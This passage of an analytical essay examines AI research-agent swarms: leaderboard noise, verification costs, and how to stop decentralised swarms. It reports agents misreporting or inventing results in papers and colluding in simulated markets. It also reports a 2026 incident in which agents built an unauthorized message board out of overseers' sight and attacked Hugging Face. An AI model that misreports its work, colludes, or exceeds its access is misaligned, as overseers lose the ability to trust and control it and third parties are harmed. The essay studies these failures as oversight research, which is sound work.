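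Prime Intellect did more whole runs than most, with 153 across 18 models. But it typically launched at least three runs per model, chose the best after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. Its leaderboard therefore reflects each model's better runs rather than its average. If a model's results are normally distributed, the best of three runs will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations better than the model's mean, and more launches increase this advantage.

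### A worked case: 1,197 trials by specialist agents

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* has more controls than most work on swarms. In this study from May 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 had fixed specialties, such as the optimizer or the architecture, but chose their own experiments. They shared a record of every trial, including failures. A program outside the agents' code scored the results, so an agent couldn't raise its score by editing the scoring program.

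The agents worked on three tasks. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge, they had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that fits in 16 megabytes. In NanoChat-D12, they had 90 minutes to train a 12-layer nanochat model with the highest possible CORE score. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, they had to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as quickly as possible.

| Task | Start | Best | Trials | Accepted changes |
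|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, val_bpb (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12, CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, seconds (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

In Parameter Golf, the swarm accepted any valid program with a lower score, however small the difference. Luck alone would produce only about six improvements in 900 trials, so most of the 36 accepted improvements are probably real. But the last two lowered val_bpb by only 0.000005 and 0.000036. If the noise is similar to the 0.0007 on Karpathy's script, these two gains are too small to distinguish from it.

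The starting score of 1.0810 is also uncertain, because it comes from the public leaderboard and the researchers didn't run the unchanged program on their own machines. They did so for CIFAR-10, where the published time was 27.30 seconds but the same code took 26.36 seconds under their procedure. The agents' 4.6% gain over that rerun would have looked like 7.9% if measured against the published time.

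The final CIFAR-10 program barely met the 96% accuracy requirement. It averaged 96.008% over ten seeds, which is eight more correct answers out of 100,000 than it needed. The agents ran 97 trials, 81 of which missed the requirement, so they had many chances to get a lucky pass. A new set of seeds could easily put the program just below 96%.

The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 is too large to be noise, since it was 0.063 and repeated runs of the larger nanochat model varied by 0.017 in total. But the original program used much less than the 90 minutes available. An agent found that some layers were using a slow attention method on the researchers' machines and replaced it, which raised CORE to 0.1695. The swarm then used the spare time to train on much more text, which produced nearly all of the remaining gain. The obvious control would be the original program trained on enough text to fill the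 90 minutes. Without it, the 38.7% mostly measures the benefit of longer training, although noticing the unused time was useful.

All three tasks used the same evaluation for the search and for the final result, with no fresh test set.

To find out what the agents' organization contributed, the researchers ran three control groups on Parameter Golf for 200 trials each and compared them with the first 200 trials of the main run.

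| Group | Best val_bpb | Accepted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the shared record | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with the shared record | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One agent with its own record | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 |

The shared record seems to have helped the most. Without it, the specialists accepted only three changes, which is no more than luck would produce. One reason is that 61.5% of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit. The rate was 19% for specialists with the record, who could see that the current champion was already close to the limit. But timeouts don't explain the whole difference, because the ten identical agents exceeded the limit almost as often (59%) and still did much better.

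Each group ran only once. If whole runs vary as much as the AutoScientists runs did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The specialists' lead over the identical agents is about one standard deviation, and their lead over the single agent is 1.6 standard deviations. Only the effect of the record, at three standard deviations, is clearly larger than the noise. These ratios are only a rough guide because the noise on Parameter Golf may be different.

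The groups also had equal numbers of trials but not necessarily equal numbers of tokens. They didn't get equal GPU time either, because trials counted even if the program crashed before using a GPU. The single agent lost 32 of its 200 trials this way while repeatedly trying similar changes to the optimizer, though it could be fair to count these as bad choices.

The study compares the group with a single agent but doesn't match their token budgets. It has no comparison group with an orchestrator, and no group of fully independent agents, because even the specialists without the record received the current champion and its score. So it provides fairly good evidence that agents benefit from reading about earlier trials, including failures. It can't show that ten agents do better than one with the same resources, or that they do better without an orchestrator.

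Repeating the comparison on Parameter Golf with five runs of each of the four groups would take up to 10,700 GPU-hours, or about $43,000 at $4 an hour. On Karpathy's five-minute script, the same number of runs and trials would take 333 GPU-hours, or about $1,300, plus the cost of the language models.

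## Wrong results, faulty peers and the cost of checking

The calculations so far assume that each agent reports the score it measured. Agents in a swarm mostly build on results they did not produce, so one wrong report can affect all of them. An agent can fail its peers in four ways, and a check that catches one fault can miss another.

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | A volunteer closes a laptop in the middle of a run | Its claim on the experiment expires |
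| It makes an honest mistake | The training text includes some of the text used for scoring | Someone reads the code or tests the program on new data |
| It reports work it did not do | It gives an average over three seeds but ran only one | Someone compares the report with the logs |
| It means harm | Its owner posts an invented score and confirms it from other accounts | An agent outside the owner's control runs the program |

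When an agent stops, the swarm loses little more than an unfinished experiment. An honest mistake can do more damage because re-running the experiment often doesn't reveal it. For example, a program that trains on the scoring text gets the same excellent score every time. Computer scientists call an agent that may send anything "Byzantine". *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies decentralized groups in which some peers give misleading answers or false confidence scores. On a leaderboard, a mistake, a false report and an attack can all look like a very good result.

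### Why the most inflated score wins

Suppose 64 agents share a champion whose true val_bpb is 0.977, and one agent reports 0.947 for a program that really scores 0.980. If the swarm averaged all 64 agents' scores, this error would shift the average by only 0.0005. But the swarm adopts the lowest score, so the program becomes the new champion with a score that is wrong by the full 0.033. A report with a smaller error might have lost to an honest result, but this one beats the champion's 0.977.

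It also makes real improvements look like failures, as a lucky score does, but on a larger scale. Every agent now starts from a program that scores 0.980 and has to beat 0.947, so even a change that improves the score by 0.009, as much as halving the batch size did, may end up in the dead-end register.

Such reports can cause trouble even when they are rare. If one report in 1,000 is badly inflated, a swarm that runs 2,300 experiments has a 90% chance of receiving at least one.

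When agents gossip every ten seconds, the false score reaches all 64 of them in under two minutes, as fast as a true one would. A re-run takes five minutes, so most agents will have started an experiment from the falsely scored result before anyone could have finished checking it. The false score then stays in first place when agents merge their leaderboards.

Competition can make this worse. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while the other ten keep going and return with a catch. A leaderboard can reward carelessness in the same way. An agent that runs every program on three seeds posts a third as many results as one that runs each program once, and it gets fewer lucky scores.

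### How often agents misreport

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured misreporting by three coding agents. Working alone, each agent chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper three times in each of 13 fields of computer science, which gave 39 papers per agent and 117 in total. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with the agent's code, logs and output files.

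| Agent and model | Paper doesn't match the files | Fake or faulty references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The first column counts papers whose numbers differ from the recorded results, or whose described method or settings differ from the code. Some of these papers contain made-up material, such as scores for comparison methods that Kimi Code never ran, but a paper also counts if it only misstates a setting. The second column covers real references with wrong details as well as invented ones. One passage in the paper's introduction gives Kimi Code's 72% as the share of papers that departed from the planned experiments. The detailed results put that share at 33% and show that the 72% refers to references.

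Codex's low rates came partly from caution. It planned about half as many experiments as the others and often called its papers pilot studies. As a result, its reports were mostly accurate, but 41% had too little evidence behind them, which can make even an accurate report a weak basis for the next experiment.

These were single agents running models from early 2026, and each wrote whole papers. An agent that posts one score from a fixed scoring program has far fewer opportunities to misreport, so the percentages don't apply to Karpathy's loop. They are more relevant to swarms that share written findings. The percentages also show that the choice of model can change the rate about fifteenfold.

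Newer models do better, but many still fail a strict test. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers. The original papers' authors proposed the directions and helped set the conditions for honest reporting. GPT-6 Astra met all of these conditions in 11 of its 15 follow-ups, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. The other six agents never did, so 114 of the 135 follow-ups failed. A single mismatch was enough to fail a follow-up, a much harsher standard than Zhang, Wang and colleagues used.

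GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best result, was also the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six, but both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order. The pass rates therefore depend heavily on the judge, though the ranking looks somewhat more reliable.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

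In the same study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether agents invent their numbers. They traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 were real numbers used in the wrong place. One agent had reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another had credited its own method with the score of the method it was meant to beat. The other six had no source in the files, though some came from earlier literature. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real but misplaced.

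*RIDAR* (2026), a system for monitoring research agents, makes a similar distinction. It classes a result as fabricated if there is no record that the agent did the work, and as misreported if the record contradicts the agent's description. Neither test shows what the agent intended, since an agent that claims ten seeds after running nine may have miscounted.

One way to check for invented numbers is to look for each reported value somewhere in the agent's files, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. In one paper, the reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a setting, not a result. The check therefore has to establish which run produced the number.

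The simplest protection for a swarm is to have a program copy the score from the log to the board, so that the agent never types it. This takes almost no effort and would prevent most misplaced numbers. Automatic checks can also work well for references. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of 49 papers from a 2026 system that checks its references as it writes, which found no invented references among the 1,814 in those papers.

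### What a re-run costs

The most direct way to check a reported score is to rerun the program before the swarm adopts it. Only claimed records need this check, so the amount of extra computation depends on how often agents claim one.

| Search | Claimed records | Computing spent on checks, one re-run each | Three re-runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's chart | 15 in 83 experiments | 15% | 35% |
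| Parameter Golf | 36 in 900 experiments | 4% | 11% |

Records become rarer as a search goes on, so checking them takes a smaller share of a long run. The number of re-runs rises sharply if the agents don't trust each other's checks. If each of 64 agents re-ran every record itself, the 36 records in Parameter Golf would need 2,304 re-runs, more than twice the number of experiments in the search.

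A swarm can avoid this by giving each claim to a few agents chosen at random. Suppose one agent in ten would confirm anything, whether from malice or because it never runs the program. The chance that three random checkers would all confirm a false score is one in 1,000. But this assumes that the claimant can't influence the choice and that the faulty agents are a small minority. In an open swarm, one person can register hundreds of agents. If that person controls half the swarm, the chance rises to one in eight.

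Re-running is harder when research involves more than one script. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 code repositories written by an automated research system. They had to set aside 92, mostly because the data or trained models were no longer available. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced their reported numbers. Many of the rest failed for practical reasons, such as broken evaluation code or, in one case, a file that contained a web page instead of a trained model. Such failures leave a claim unverified but don't show that it is false.

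Human research has similar problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of 26% of them. Karpathy's loop is unusually easy to check because its runs are short and its data is fixed.

Even a successful re-run shows only that the code produces the reported number. In eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their results, the code didn't match the reported method. One paper credited an improvement to one way of adding features to the data, but its code used a different technique. In seven of the full set of 96 repositories, test answers leaked into training or model selection. Shen and colleagues found these faults by reading the code, so a swarm needs to read code as well as re-run it. A wrong description of the method may do little immediate harm when the goal is a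 score on a fixed task, but it will mislead any agent that tries to apply the idea elsewhere.

### Signed records and reputation

A signed record makes these checks much easier. It can contain the score, the seed, the type of GPU, the log, and a fingerprint of each program file. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The agent signs the record with a private key, so others can tell who issued it and whether it has changed since. This takes a fraction of a second and a few kilobytes.

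But an agent can also write and sign a false log. The record gives others the exact program to run, and if the result fails when they run it, they can identify who sent it.

Records of who ran what can also prevent honest mistakes. *A Society of Researchers* describes a deployment in which an agent listed the jobs running on shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The system kept the agents' identities separate, except on the shared computers.

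Complete records also let other agents do much of the auditing. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists used audit agents to find the code behind a result, reproduce the result, and detect leaked test data and forbidden downloads. Few systems let outsiders do this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of what reviewers can inspect in each public system, for the finding that published systems seldom release the seeds and intermediate output needed to check a result.

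An automatic check should not reject everything it can't confirm. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces numbers to the runs that produced them. When it confirmed a number, it was right in 78 of 85 cases, but it confirmed only about a quarter of all results. Most of the rest were also correct, so a swarm that deleted every unconfirmed result would lose far more good results than bad ones.

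Reputation takes even less compute than re-running because it reuses checks the swarm has already made. An agent's reputation could be based on the share of its claims that others have reproduced. However, a good record is only weak evidence that the next claim will hold up. If an agent's first 20 claims have all held up, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. An attacker can also build a good record to exploit later, and the owner of an honest agent can replace its model overnight. So reputation is more useful for deciding how often to check an agent than for deciding whether to check it at all.

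### Why copies are not independent witnesses

Some checks require judgment, such as deciding whether a program leaks test data. Suppose an agent misses a certain kind of leak 20% of the time. If three agents made their errors independently, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the three are copies of one model and always overlook the same cases, all three will still miss it 20% of the time.

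*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this effect in a panel of nine language models. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For the panel of nine, this gives 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation ρ would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes.

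Using models from several companies should lower the correlation but doesn't remove it, and it means paying for and maintaining more than one system. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. They tested proposing ideas rather than checking them, but the result suggests that models from different companies may share some blind spots.

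Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human checkers, and it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Their tracing program, which uses no language model, accepted 7. On results not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correct.

Re-running a program is less affected by shared blind spots because the score comes from the computer, not the agent's opinion. Two copies of one model can provide two useful measurements if both actually run the program, but they are much less useful as two opinions on whether the experiment was a fair test.

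### Results faster than people can read them

People could check results more independently, but swarms can easily produce more than people can read. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira described swarms that had worked on optimization theory and physical science for a few weeks with almost no scientific guidance. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. The agents produced eight proposals for laboratory experiments and enough material for 45 papers, 22 of which were already complete drafts. If each item took three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53.

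This is an estimate, and the researchers think three days is probably too short. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is correct.

The agents corrected some serious mistakes themselves. They had built a program to produce bounds for optimization problems and proofs that another program could check. At first they reported valid proofs for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later ran an audit and found that the checking program accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the checker, withdrew their claim and kept the old records. Only 188 of the original proofs passed the repaired checker, and a fresh attempt raised the number to 203.

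Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents found every known error before a person had looked at the work. That is encouraging, but nobody reviewed the same material independently, so we can't tell how many errors the agents missed. Human review is also an imperfect standard, since reviewers in the trials the paper cites found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts.

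They propose that machines check whatever they can, that agents review the rest, and that experts check a random sample of what the agents accept. A sample can give a useful estimate of the error rate, but showing that the rate is low takes many checks. If experts examine 30 claims and find no errors, the true rate could still be almost 10%. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors. At three days each, 300 checks would take 900 working days, so sampling is practical only if experts can check a claim much faster than a whole paper.

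### Institutions for agents

Another response is to make checking part of some agents' job. *A Society of Researchers* proposes that agents compete for computing budgets, and reports on a running version, Research City, with about 10,000 agents. A few hundred are principal investigators, who propose projects and direct groups of other agents. Some agents are "skeptics", who try to replicate or refute other agents' results. Skeptics never exchange messages with the investigators they check, which makes it harder for either side to influence the other.

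Skeptics apply for computing time like everyone else, and their funding doesn't depend on whether the original claim survives. This is sensible, because rewarding only successful replications would encourage them to confirm everything, and rewarding only refutations would encourage careless tests. *A Society of Researchers* also cites an experiment with simulated markets to argue that rules need enforcement. In that experiment, enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt telling them not to collude made no reliable difference.

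In Research City, one laboratory reported a small benefit from growing a large language model out of a smaller trained one, but left open whether to count the computing used to train the smaller model. An independent laboratory rebuilt the experiment, counted all the computing, and found a larger benefit, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Its three runs of the standard method varied by far less than the improvement. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree, and the human in charge has opened a new round of funding to settle it.

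The replication process worked as intended here, though the result is still unsettled and outside researchers have not yet reviewed the papers. The team behind Research City hasn't compared it with an ordinary swarm or an orchestrator on the same budget. Agents can write proposals with almost no effort, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly 100, so reviewers can also become a bottleneck.

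Two related designs encourage checking in different ways. MACC rewards agents through a shared board for both new results and successful reproductions. ClawdLab has critics review work within each laboratory before it receives further resources. *A Society of Researchers* describes both but doesn't test them against its own design.

### Stopping a swarm with no center

If an orchestrator adopts a false result, its owner can correct the plan and send out new instructions. In a volunteer swarm, each owner can stop only their own agents. The owner of a shared board can delete a bad entry or close the board, but agents that have already copied the result can keep using it. A gossip network has no shared board, so neither of these remedies is available.

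Designers could add a stop signal by having every machine check, before each experiment, for a notice signed by the project's founders. The notice would spread as fast as a score does, and the last five-minute experiments would end about five minutes after it arrived. But owners could remove the check from their own machines, and whoever held the signing key would have central control over the swarm. Requiring signatures from three of five people would at least divide that control.

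*A Society of Researchers* argues that people should keep control of the computing budget. Agents might eventually rewrite the society's calls, review rules and other texts, but they can't create more computing power by editing a document. This would work well for a laboratory that owns all the machines, but less well for a swarm that runs on volunteers' GPUs, which have many owners. Companies that supply the language models could still refuse service, but that wouldn't stop agents running on downloaded models.

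Having one owner doesn't guarantee control either. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software service into an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *A Society of Researchers*, the group came up with its own recruiters, vetoes and signed messages, and one agent became important in assigning tasks. A swarm that starts without an orchestrator can therefore acquire one its owner never chose.

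Bariach argues from a similar concern that making each agent well behaved isn't enough, because their shared environment also needs rules and a way to enforce them. For research swarms, those rules include limits on what agents can access. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents full access to the machine the agents ran on, and now advise others to use a separate machine with no access to systems that other people depend on.

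A swarm may still be easier to oversee than one very capable agent. Agents that work together have to put some of their plans and results into messages, which an auditor can read. A single agent can keep the same plans in its private reasoning, and the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The July incident offers some support for this view, since independent investigators later counted the agents on the message board and described how they had organized themselves.

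But they did so after the attack, and the agents had been using a channel nobody meant them to have. A shared log helps only if it contains the messages that matter and someone reads it in time. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm. Other agents would therefore have to do most of the reading, and they may miss the same errors as the agents they are checking.
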